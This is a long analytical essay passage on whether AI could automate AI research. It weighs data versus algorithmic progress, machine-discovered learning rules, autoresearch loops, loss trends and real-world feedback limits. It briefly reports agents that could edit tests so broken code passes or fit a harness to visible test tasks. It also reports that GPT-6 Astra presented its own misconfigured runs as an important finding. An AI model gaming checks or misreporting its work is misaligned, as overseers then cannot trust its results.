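Reed doubts that AI will quickly find a much better algorithm, partly because researchers seem to have found few so far. He thinks better data produced most of the gains in what models can do with a given amount of computing. Beren Millidge argues the same in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Millidge could name few algorithmic changes from the previous three years or so that had a massive effect. The main ones were mid-training (a stage between general and final training) and reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, both of which depend heavily on the data.

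*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on Dwarkesh Patel's website, tried to separate the two. It took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. In the largest training runs, which used 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data cut the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0. Replacing the recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Replacing both cut it by a factor of about 15, well short of the 44 that multiplying the two factors would give, so the split between data and recipe is only approximate.

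The researchers warn against concluding that work on models hardly mattered. Many changes to the recipes were meant to keep very large training runs from breaking down, which doesn't help small runs. Small models also gain more from carefully chosen text because they have less room for useless text.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the switch from LSTMs, an older network design, to Transformers accounts for 72% of the measured gains in algorithmic efficiency, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of computing. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Most other innovations each improved efficiency by a factor of less than 1.5. The experiment on Patel's website is compatible with these results, since it started from GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, and so excluded the largest gain.

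These results suggest that big algorithmic improvements happen, but rarely. Forethought's argument depends on another big one, and a steady supply of small refinements might not add up to it. The evidence is also indirect. Both studies measured how much computing a model needs, but Forethought's argument is about how much experience it needs, and an algorithm can improve one without improving the other.

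An AI searching for better algorithms with a fixed stock of chips can run many small tests but few large ones, and small tests would have badly underrated the Transformer. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, from 6.3-fold with 10¹⁵ operations of training to 26-fold with 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 10²³ gives over 20,000-fold, although the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸. More realistic tasks would not solve this problem, because the AI would still lack the computing power for many large tests.

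Even if most past progress came from data, automated research might still speed up progress. According to *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Ryan Greenblatt suggested that an automated researcher could test many of the improvements in data simply by training models on different selections of text and comparing them.

### How to choose between two algorithms

Suppose an AI has invented two learning algorithms and must decide which to develop further. Reed argues that it could not judge between them without a real and diverse set of problems to test them on, which evolution had and an isolated data centre would lack.

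Forethought replies that the AI could develop an algorithm on some digital tasks, test it on very different digital tasks and a few real ones, and repeat until it finds one that transfers well. Forethought suggests developing on code and mathematics, then testing on general computer use, the online game *World of Warcraft*, specialised accounting software and convoluted government IT systems. The numbers in the table below are invented because I have no measurements to draw on.

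 They show how much practice each algorithm needs to reach a skilled person's level, as a multiple of what a person needs.

| Task family | Use | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and mathematics | Development | 2 | 5 |
| General computer use and *World of Warcraft* | First transfer test | 40 | 6 |
| Accounting software and government IT systems | Second transfer test | 60 | 8 |
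| Negotiating with suppliers | Real check | 300 | 200 |

Algorithm A looks better during development, but the transfer tests show that it is specialised to code and mathematics, so the AI drops it and works on B. This answers part of Reed's objection, because digital tasks can expose an overspecialised algorithm if they differ enough from one another. The AI also needs only to rank the algorithms correctly, which takes less realism than training a model for a particular job.

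Yet B is very bad at negotiation. In this example, every family of digital tasks lets a learner save its position, try again from the same point and see the result quickly. Suppose B learns fast because it returns to a situation and tries each option in turn. It can't do this in a negotiation, because the supplier remembers its last offer. B's success on four unfamiliar kinds of software is then much weaker evidence of general learning ability than it seems, because all four share the feature that B relies on.

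Testing B on a few real tasks would reveal the problem only if they included a kind B fails at. If B fails at a fifth of all kinds of real work, testing it on five randomly chosen kinds would miss this 33% of the time (0.8⁵), and testing it on twenty would miss it 1% of the time. But an AI in a hurry would probably choose real tasks that finish quickly, which are the ones most like its digital tasks.

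Repeating the procedure also makes the tests less reliable. Once an AI has used accounting software to choose between a hundred versions of an algorithm, accounting software is no longer an independent test. Random variation makes this worse. In *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026), one machine-written algorithm trained three agents on the same simulated robot task with different random seeds, and they scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9. An AI can guard against both problems by repeating each test and holding back some task families until the end, but this requires more computing and more environments.

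### Learning rules found by machines

Researchers have already used machines to search for learning rules and then tested those rules on new tasks. A team at Google DeepMind (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) had many agents learn different games with one shared rule. The rule was a neural network that took in an agent's rewards and predictions and determined how the agent should change. It started random, and an outer training process adjusted it so that the agents scored higher.

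Disco57, a learning rule discovered on 57 Atari games, also worked on two other collections of games, ProcGen and DMLab-30. Oh and colleagues then added both collections to the discovery set to produce Disco103, and tested the two rules on three further games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. The discovered rules matched or beat leading human-designed algorithms on several benchmarks, and they improved as the discovery set grew larger and more varied. These results support the claim that learning algorithms transfer, even when the algorithm is a trained network. They do not show human-like sample efficiency, since each agent in the published Atari test trained for 200 million steps.

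Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, tested how artificial the discovery tasks can be. Gaspard replaced the human-made games with sixteen meaningless ones. The state of each game is a list of 32 numbers, the agent has four possible actions, and a random neural network computes what happens next. The reward is

*r = −½·[a ≠ π(s)] + ½·f(s′)*

The bracket equals 1 if the agent's action *a* differs from the one chosen by a hidden random strategy *π*, and 0 if they match. The function *f*, another random network, scores the next state *s′* between −1 and 1.

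New agents then learned six human-made games, practicing each for 4 million steps. The table compares their average scores with those of agents that used the rule before its training, Disco103, or the human-designed algorithm DQN.

| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN | Share of the gap to DQN that GREMLIN closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 | 65% |
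| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 | 62% |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 | 27% |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 | 19% |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 | 49% |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 | 37% |

Remarkably, training on meaningless games improved the rule on all six real ones. But GREMLIN closed an average of only 43% of the gap between random play and DQN on the real games, compared with 96% on four generated games that Gaspard had kept out of training. Anyone who had tested the rule only on new games from the same generator would have badly overestimated its performance on real games, much as in the example of algorithm B.

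The generated games give a reward at every step and always last 128 steps. In Acrobot, an agent has to swing a jointed arm until it has enough momentum to reach a target, and it loses a point for every step before that. After 500,000 steps, GREMLIN's agents almost never reached the target, while DQN's had nearly finished learning. By 4 million steps, four of GREMLIN's five agents had learned to reach it. The rule transferred to a problem unlike those it came from, but it was slow, and Forethought's argument requires speed. A longer search might have helped. Gaspard's took 225 million steps, while the search for Disco57 took about 34 billion.

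Real work also involves other people who adapt. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) tested Disco103, which was developed on single-agent games, in teams whose other members were also learning. After a short period of training, the team's score in a navigation task rose by 1.07. But when Luo and Li paired the trained agent with its partner's original, untrained version, the score was 0.12 lower than before training, so the apparent progress depended on changes in the partner. With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook MAPPO, a standard human-designed method for teams, both with its own partner and with unfamiliar ones.

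The discovered rule, Disco103, held up better than the human-designed MAPPO in the cooking game Overcooked, which was not used to discover it, but neither method produced an agent that could join a new team. MAPPO's agents scored 18.5 with the partners they had trained with and 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. Disco103's agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners and bumped into them less than half as often as MAPPO's did. Training with either method lowered agents' scores with unfamiliar partners, by 9.8 points for MAPPO and about 3.4 for Disco103.

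A language model can also write learning algorithms as ordinary code. In RLDiscover, a model rewrites parts of three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, and the system tests each version by training agents with it. The evolved versions beat their starting points on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. For SAC, one of the three algorithms, the median gain was 39.8% when the search began from the researchers' own basic version, but only 2.6% on nine of the tasks when it began from stronger public versions. Much of the larger gain may therefore have come from fixing weaknesses in the basic version.

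Li and colleagues then took four of the evolved SAC programs, each developed on one simulated movement task, and tested them on eight others. Three improved results on six or seven of the eight tasks. The fourth improved only two, because it changed its behaviour after fixed numbers of steps that suited its original task. People could find this fault by reading the code, which would be much harder with a rule like Disco103. All nine tasks involved simulated bodies learning to move, so the experiment provides little evidence about transfer to very different work.

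### How long the search might take

The argument does not establish how quickly AI could find a learning algorithm as efficient as a person's, because human learning proves only that one can exist. Davidson expects AI to find one quickly, and Forethought imagines AI companies searching many possible paradigms in parallel. But Reed told Transformer that automated researchers will probably be worst at finding new paradigms.

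Parallel search takes less compute if the AI can discard bad candidates early. Li and colleagues estimated that fully testing 230 candidates would take 1,330 GPU-hours, and they cut this to about 87 by giving most candidates only a brief trial. But a trial of 50,000 steps can eliminate an algorithm that starts slowly and would have ended up best. This shortcut would be riskier with language models, where an algorithm's advantage may appear only in large training runs.

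A reader of Forethought's essay raised a more basic problem. As AI research moves into new areas, researchers have to learn to judge ideas well when nobody has much experience with them, and learning this may itself require human-like sample efficiency. If so, the AI would need the algorithm before it could do the research to find it. Forethought had partly anticipated this in a footnote, suggesting that people could keep doing the parts of research where data is scarce, and that an AI working without them could compensate with constant checking and very long thinking, although this would slow it down considerably.

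## AI research as a real training ground inside the laboratory

An AI may not need to learn from as few examples as a human does if it can practise a job constantly in its real setting. AI research is such a job for an AI company, because the company owns the code, the chips and the records of past experiments. It can train a successor on the actual work without first simulating a customer, a hospital or a court.

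Forethought gives this as a reason not to expect a large data bottleneck once AI is improving AI software. If a model is weak at some research task, the company can study its failures in the real setting. AIs can then think for a long time to write good demonstrations of the task, write tests and grading criteria, or design an environment that exercises the missing skill. Human experts can help with all of this until fairly late in the process. Running more experiments also doesn't use up data, because researchers can train a hundred versions of a model on the same text.

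Such an environment is highly realistic on four of the five lines. The model sees the company's real code, uses its real tools, gets the results of real training runs and works on experiments that researchers want done. The fifth line, the score, is good for some kinds of research and poor for others.

### Which research tasks a program can score

Most of the fast scores measure either time or loss. Loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. The model reads a text and gives a probability to each token that actually comes next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

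*L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)*

If a model gives the correct token a probability of 50% in one place and 25% in the next, its average loss over the two is about 1.04, and a lower loss is better. Researchers measure loss on text that they kept out of training, so a model can't lower it by memorising the answers. Loss also gives useful feedback on almost every experiment, unlike a pass-or-fail test.

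| Research task | Possible score | Wait for the score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on the chips | Running time, provided the output is correct | Seconds or minutes | The kernel may be wrong on inputs that nobody tested |
| Improving a training recipe | Loss, or time to reach a target loss | Minutes or hours on a small model | The gain may disappear on a large model |
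| Running a large cluster | Share of time the chips spend on useful work | Days or weeks | Serious faults are rare, and practising on them is expensive |
| Choosing a research direction | No agreed score | Months or years | Nobody learns what the rejected directions would have produced |

AI has already done well at the tasks in the first row. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, writes many versions of a program, scores them automatically and develops the best ones further. According to the essay *Recursive Self-Improvement*, AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel used to train Google's Gemini models by 23%. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the earlier method.

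Large training runs are much harder to practise on. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, cites outside estimates that the biggest runs last three to four months. If GRPO needed eight attempts to compare, they would occupy eight clusters for three or four months, or one cluster for at least two years. A company can practise on smaller runs, but some faults appear only when many thousands of chips work together.

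In their survey of self-improvement research, Chen and colleagues divide the choice of a research direction into two problems, first deciding what is worth testing and then checking whether the result is good. A better verifier would help with checking results but not with deciding what to test, since it can score only the experiments that somebody has proposed.

### A loop of 700 experiments

Karpathy's autoresearch program shows what an AI can do when its experiments can be scored quickly. An agent repeatedly changes a model's training code, trains the model for a few minutes, and keeps the change only if the loss falls. *Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that on nanochat, Karpathy's small project for training a chatbot, the agent ran about 700 experiments and found about 20 changes that still worked beyond the short trials. The time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell from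 2.02 hours to 1.80.

This is an 11% saving, or about 0.6% per change if all 20 helped equally. Only about 3% of the experiments led to a lasting improvement, but a company can accept that success rate when each experiment takes five minutes and all 700 would take only 58 hours of computing.

Checking whether changes carry over to the larger model is important because random variation can make useless changes look helpful. If this happened to 5% of 680 useless changes, the loop would accept about 34 of them, more than the number of real improvements. A small model is a kind of simulator for a large one, with its own sim-to-real gap. The company can measure that gap directly because it also owns the larger model.

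Autoresearch improved nanochat's training code, while the agent itself stayed the same. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write one round of improvement as

*X⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = I⁽ᵏ⁾(X⁽ᵏ⁾; Φ⁽ᵏ⁾)*

where *X* is the thing being improved, *I* is the improver and *Φ* is the feedback. Here *X* is the training code, *I* is the agent and *Φ* is the loss. Each round changes *X* and leaves *I* alone. Liu and colleagues warn that a system can keep producing better agents without becoming any better at producing them.

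A company could turn this loop into a training environment for the agent. The company would start several attempts from the same code, score each by how far the loss fell, and use GRPO to reinforce the choices that led to the largest falls. The agent would then be practising real research, but only research that gives results within minutes.

*Recursive Self-Improvement* concludes that people still have to set the objective and keep the real score out of the agent's reach. In another of its cases, an agent spent 17 hours and about $50 of computing on Kimi K3's harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Afterwards, the model solved 79 of 89 tasks, up from 69. But an agent can adapt the harness to test tasks it can see, and it can make broken code pass if it can edit the tests. HarnessOpt-Bench, a benchmark that scores such changes on hidden tasks, found that the results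 of 111 runs varied sharply with the model and the task.

### Racing to train a small model

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest open to humans and AI agents. METR (2026) describes the task as training a small language model to a target loss on FineWeb, a web text dataset, as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. By April 2026, AI agents were credited with four recent records. Entrants change the model's design, write faster kernels and improve the optimizer, the rule for updating the model's weights based on its errors. These are all ordinary parts of research on pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training.

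Some results from this small contest have worked at full scale. Muon, the optimizer behind the third record, was later used to train GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, two large Chinese models. This is good evidence that work in a cheap environment can improve expensive models. However, people found Muon. The agents' records all came much later, when the easier gains had probably gone.

METR also warns that the agents may have seen relevant ideas in their training data, through public code or published papers. The contest's history lists only successes, so readers can't tell how many attempts failed before each record. The model trained in the contest has just 124 million parameters, so while the four records show that agents can compete with people on this task, they don't show how well the agents would judge an idea that helps only in a model thousands of times larger.

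### OpenAI's falling loss

If AI agents were greatly improving pretraining inside the companies, one might expect loss to fall faster. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). It covers 13 models and gives their loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code that the company kept out of training.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In terms of probability, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token 37%, GPT-4 gave it 40% and the later model 47%. (These are geometric averages.)

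In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years.

The record contains dates and losses, so it shows that something changed but not what. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis, which would help separate better methods from bigger runs. Pachocki mentions AI's role, but only as a forecast that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it already has in mathematics.

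One plausible explanation needs little help from AI. gw points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its old problems, applied two years of ordinary human research and then used computing power it had been unable to use before. gw doesn't claim this is definitely right, but thinks any other explanation has to be better. The timing fits well, since the model appeared close to the bend in the chart.

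Part of the bend may also come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. The post expresses doubt about Ord's explanation. It also mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens.

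The same chart shows why loss is an incomplete measure of progress. GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 and was far more capable, but their losses were similar. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period therefore came from training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply to Pachocki that includes Anthropic's own loss curve, also notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A company that trained its research agents only to lower loss would miss everything a model learns in environments.

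The reverse has happened in 2026. Loss has fallen much faster, but the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has not sped up to match. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If so, better prediction need not improve performance on long tasks by as much.

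### Evidence that AI speeds up research

The best direct evidence on AI's role comes from Anthropic, where METR had unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check METR's reasoning about the cause.

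Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI would have to help researchers to produce this result. A model's capability depends on both software and training computation. If computation grows at its old rate, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour *L* and experimental computing *C* matter equally, the rate of software progress is proportional to

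*L^½ × C^½*

With the same computing power, making software progress two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much effective labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because each further improvement is harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times. By the same formula, ten times the labour gives only about 3.2 times the software progress, because a researcher with ten times as many ideas still has to wait for chips to test them on.

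In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation for Anthropic's speed-up. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Nobody credited coding agents for that, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's similar single jump in late 2025 may be the same change happening later. This objection is serious because it fits the public data on both companies, but the redacted evidence might refute it.

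Counts of code don't resolve the disagreement. Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its Claude models wrote over 80% of its merged code by May 2026. METR (2026) notes that the amount of merged code rose eightfold but warns that code is difficult to convert into research productivity. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that an eightfold rise still implies individual researchers became more than twice as productive. John Schulman told Patel that even a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher 100 times more productive, partly because the model can't check its own work well enough.

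### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, which does research about AI, has tested models on work that requires this kind of judgment. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a collection of tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The models have to gather context and use tools. Graders check their work against the standards Epoch expects of a human employee, and a model's score is the share of those standards it meets. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

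Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round with an average score of 65%. Hong and colleagues stress that this doesn't put them 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier requirements. On every task, the models' work would have needed rejection or revision if an employee had submitted it. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that takes judgment. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to design feasible experiments.

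In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. This mistake would do little damage in Karpathy's loop, where a badly configured run gives a high loss and the agent discards the change. An open-ended experiment has no comparable metric for catching the mistake, so the researcher has to notice that the result looks suspicious.

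*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, reports the next round of tests. It covered six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the Epoch Capabilities Index. None of the six met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. Leading on general benchmarks was therefore not enough to do this work to a professional standard.

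Models also tend to favour their own output when they grade work, which is a particular problem for self-training. A company might want an older model to grade its successor's research plans, since people grade too slowly to score thousands of rollouts. If the grader gives higher scores to the sort of plan it would have written, training will make the successor more like the grader instead of better at research.

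Epoch's work differs from designing and training a leading model, so the scores don't measure how close AI is to automating an AI laboratory. There are also few tasks, and people may disagree about the grades. But both kinds of work involve planning experiments and interpreting results, and the failures in these areas are large enough to matter. These failures may not last long. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

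### Going beyond the best human examples

Forethought expects two further difficulties even though the laboratory provides a real setting for training. The first is data quality. Much recent progress came from better human examples, which companies got by filtering poor text out of the training data or paying experts to demonstrate their work. For example, OpenAI reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models. Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that companies can easily get this way. Once AI is better than the people and software it learned from, companies have to construct better examples instead of collecting them.

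A company can do this by setting problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Reinforcement learning can then discover solutions that nobody has demonstrated. AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method is a small example of a result beyond what humans had achieved, and the machine-checked proofs described earlier are larger ones. Open-ended measures such as training time also work above the human level, so training time remains just as good a score after an agent beats the fastest human entry in the speedrun.

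Where no checker exists, Forethought suggests that an AI could think for much longer than usual to write a demonstration. Training would then teach the successor to produce work of that quality quickly. A method called iterated distillation and amplification repeats this process. The approach works only if the extra thinking improves the demonstration, or if the AI can recognise its best attempts.

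Suppose a model writes a good research plan one time in ten, and a judge approves 80% of the good plans and 20% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 plans, the judge approves 80 good and 180 bad ones, so only 31% of the plans used to train the successor are good. This is three times the original share, but the successor still learns mostly from bad plans. If the judge approved 95% of the good plans and 5% of the bad ones, the share would be 68%, and with a proof checker it would be nearly 100%.

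GPT-6 Astra misread its own failed runs, which suggests that current models can be poor judges of research. This makes the countermeasure weaker than the first. People could judge the plans for a while, but their help becomes less useful as the AI overtakes them. A third option is to build environments where the AI has to make better software than any that exists. This may work for speed or accuracy, which a program can measure, but it is harder when "better" means easier for other researchers to build on.

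Forethought gives one reason to think the whole effect may be small. In many areas, data quality has been approaching the human ceiling for some time, yet software progress may not have slowed there. Both claims are uncertain, and companies may still have had plenty of expert knowledge left to collect.

### New methods without a human literature

The other problem arises when AI invents something. A model can work with the Transformer because its training data includes millions of blog posts, tutorials, answers and pieces of code that explain or use it. No such material exists for a replacement that an AI has just invented, so the AI may do worse than people at research on it, even if it matched them on the old methods. Forethought calls this the "paradigm tax". The same problem affects new programming languages, and new ways of organising research could make the training environments that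 people built less useful.

A model with poor sample efficiency can't learn the new method from one good paper, as a person might, so adding the paper to the successor's training data would help only a little. A company that kept its old methods to avoid this problem would give up promising ideas. Forethought expects the problem to slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it, and proposes several ways to reduce it.

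- AI can write the missing literature itself, with many explanations, examples and programs that use the method in different settings. This takes computing power that companies don't have to spend on methods people have already explained. Forethought also acknowledges that synthetic text often teaches less than human text, and that mixtures containing some human text often work better than synthetic text alone. For a brand-new method, there may be no human text to add.
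- Companies can build practice tasks from the new method's own code. Cursor's deleted-feature exercise needs only working code and tests, so it should apply to a training program that AI wrote last week. That would teach a successor to implement the method, but not when to use it.
- Researchers can improve the learning algorithm so that one write-up teaches more. Forethought expects this to remove the cost eventually, but not until late in the process, when AI training is about as sample-efficient as human learning.
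- A model can study the method in its context while working, without any change to its weights. Epoch's test gives a reason for caution here. Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphic style, and it still produced a cluttered chart where Epoch's designer made a simple one.

An AI company could measure the paradigm tax now, using methods it has never published. It could give an agent the same improvement task in two training programs, one built on a well-known method and the other on a secret one. The agent would get the code and a short description of each, and human researchers new to the secret method would attempt the same tasks for comparison. If the agent's results dropped much more than the researchers' did from the well-known method to the secret one, the company would know that its AI still depended on human writing. It could then give the agent AI-written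 tutorials and practice tasks, one kind at a time, and see how much of the loss each recovered.

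## Skills whose feedback comes only from the outside world

AI research is unusual because it happens on an AI company's own premises. For most other jobs, someone else owns both the setting and the records of how the work went. Reed bases the strongest case against the weak claim on this difference, arguing that even a very capable AI could not supply the missing practice from inside a data centre.

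### Missing steps and missing preferences

Reed thinks coding is a misleading guide to how much training data exists. Published code is the work itself, but the text from most other jobs is description, commentary and advice. Many books explain how to raise money for a startup, for example, but no public archive holds thousands of complete negotiations with investors. Reed compares training on text about the work to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

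Reed gives the card game Dominion as one example. The internet has plenty of strategy advice for it, and Anthropic's Claude can write persuasively about the game without being great at it. This shows the gap between describing a task and doing it, but it is a poor example of missing data, since an AI could program the rules and learn by playing against itself.

Reed thinks that even a huge gain in sample efficiency doesn't help where there is no relevant data. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, getting AI to its current level at coding would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most jobs are now in the position coding would have been in without the internet.

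Reed's other argument, which he calls more speculative, is the one about preferences that people have not yet revealed by buying, voting or walking away. He credits this idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners could not run an economy well because the knowledge they needed was scattered among millions of people, each familiar with local conditions. Prices let those people coordinate without anyone gathering it all. Hayek later described competition as a way of discovering facts that nobody would otherwise know. Reed's isolated data centre is in the planner's position. (A footnote adds that Ludwig von Mises made the point first.)

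Hayek's two ideas have different consequences for AI training. A company with enough money and cooperation could collect much of the scattered knowledge, because it already exists, but it cannot collect facts that will not exist until competition produces them.

### Attempts that take months

Dwarkesh Patel reaches a similar conclusion by considering how training works. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he asks how a company would train an AI to build a business, win court cases or help a candidate win an election. One of his examples is Lyndon Johnson's win in the 1948 Senate race in Texas. GRPO trains a model by comparing several attempts at the same task, but nobody can run that race eight times. Such tasks also take months or years, and the world changes before the next attempt begins.

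Learning from final outcomes would be slow even if each attempt took few resources, because it would require many attempts. Suppose one campaign strategy wins 60% of races and another wins 50%. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), a researcher would need about 390 races with each strategy to tell which was better.

Besides election results, political candidates get daily feedback from polls, donations and arguments with voters, and they bring a lifetime's knowledge of people to the job. An AI adviser could use the same signals, so it would learn much more from a campaign than whether the candidate won. But most of those signals, like the election result, come from campaigning.

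### Three kinds of feedback

How far Reed's argument reaches depends on where a task's feedback comes from.

| Feedback | Examples | What a company needs to get it | Does Reed's argument apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can be computed | Whether a proof is valid; how fast a program runs; who won a game of Dominion | A checker and computing power | No |
| Exists but is private | Why a factory scrapped a batch of chips; which settlement offers an insurer accepted | Permission, payment or new recordings | Partly, because a data centre can't produce the records but a company may be able to buy them |
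| Has to be created by acting | Whether people will buy a new kind of product; how rivals respond to a price cut; which of two drone designs works better in combat | A real trial | Yes |

Most jobs involve more than one kind of feedback. A program can check whether a lawyer's citations exist, and a law firm's files show which past offers the other side accepted, but only a hearing will show how a judge responds to a new argument.

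Some feedback that seems to require action already exists as private information. A voter who has chosen a candidate can tell a pollster, and past purchases help predict future ones. Reed's argument is most convincing for reactions to something new and reactions that depend on what other people do.

Even there, Reed sets a high standard for the simulator. He argues that no simulator, however intelligent, could produce the relevant data, but a company only needs simulated customers realistic enough for useful practice. Human experts also act without this data. An entrepreneur launches a product before knowing who will buy it, and an AI that did this as well as an experienced entrepreneur would be very valuable. So Reed's argument is a good reason to doubt that an isolated AI could become far better than people at these tasks, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could become competent.

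### Recording people at work

Forethought's plan to record 1,000 people in each occupation for four months, with screen capture and head cameras, is a way to obtain private feedback. It would produce

*1,000 × 4/12 ≈ 333 person-years*

or about eight full careers of 40 years. At 2,000 working hours a year, it comes to 667,000 hours per occupation. Reed's guess for coding without the internet was tens of billions of hours, and even 20 billion would be 30,000 times as much. The plan therefore depends on a far more sample-efficient learning algorithm, which Forethought expects AI to have found by then.

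The cost looks manageable. Paying each participant $25,000 would cost $25 million for one occupation and $20 billion for 800. Greenblatt estimated OpenAI's total spending in 2025 at about $30 billion.

A bigger problem is that the 333 years would come in four-month pieces. No recording would follow a two-year lawsuit from filing to verdict. The AI would get fragments of many cases, and would often see a decision without learning how it turned out. Old emails and case files could fill in some outcomes if the firms handed them over. Forethought also accepts that some skills belong to a single role, and that an AI would have to learn those more slowly by shadowing the one person who has them.

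Cameras also miss tacit knowledge, which people use but can't fully put into words. A recording shows an engineer adjusting a machine but may not show why the engineer suspected a fault. Reed discussed with Transformer an extreme version of the plan, in which every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wears a camera, narrates their work and answers the AI's questions. He suspects the company would need months of recordings just to begin, the first round of training would fail, and researchers would then have to work out how to use this new kind of data.

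Employers may refuse to take part at all. For many firms, private data are what keeps competitors from copying them, and Forethought notes that the most successful sales pitch for business AI is currently a promise never to train on the customer's data. It suggests two ways round this:

- An AI company could pay more than the firm's expected future profits, perhaps in its own shares, because a model trained on the data could be useful across the whole economy.
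- The two could agree that a model trained on the firm's data will work only for that firm. This protects the firm's advantage but slows learning, because the AI company can't pool data from several firms.

Forethought acknowledges that either deal could fail if firms distrust the AI company, employees resist being replaced or the law prevents it. It expects competition to make such refusals less common, since firms without AI would struggle against a rival that had it.

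Reed also considers recording, suggesting in a footnote that an AI company could build its own factories and pay the workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. He thinks this may well happen but would still tie the pace of AI progress to the company's involvement in the physical economy. Forethought and Reed therefore agree that real data will be needed, and disagree mainly about how much and how quickly companies can get it.

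### What companies have bought and recorded

AI developers' demand for workplace records grew quickly in 2025 and 2026. Protege, which helps firms sell data, handled at least $100 million of deals in the first seven and a half months of 2026, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025, according to *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 科创板日报. Gizmodo explains that buyers use such records to build simulated workplaces where agents practise office tasks.

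Many of the startups selling data to AI labs are closing down. SimpleClosure, which helps startups shut down, has handled over 150 data deals since April, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). One founder received about $25,000 for his company's code and expected around $15,000 more for its messages and documents.

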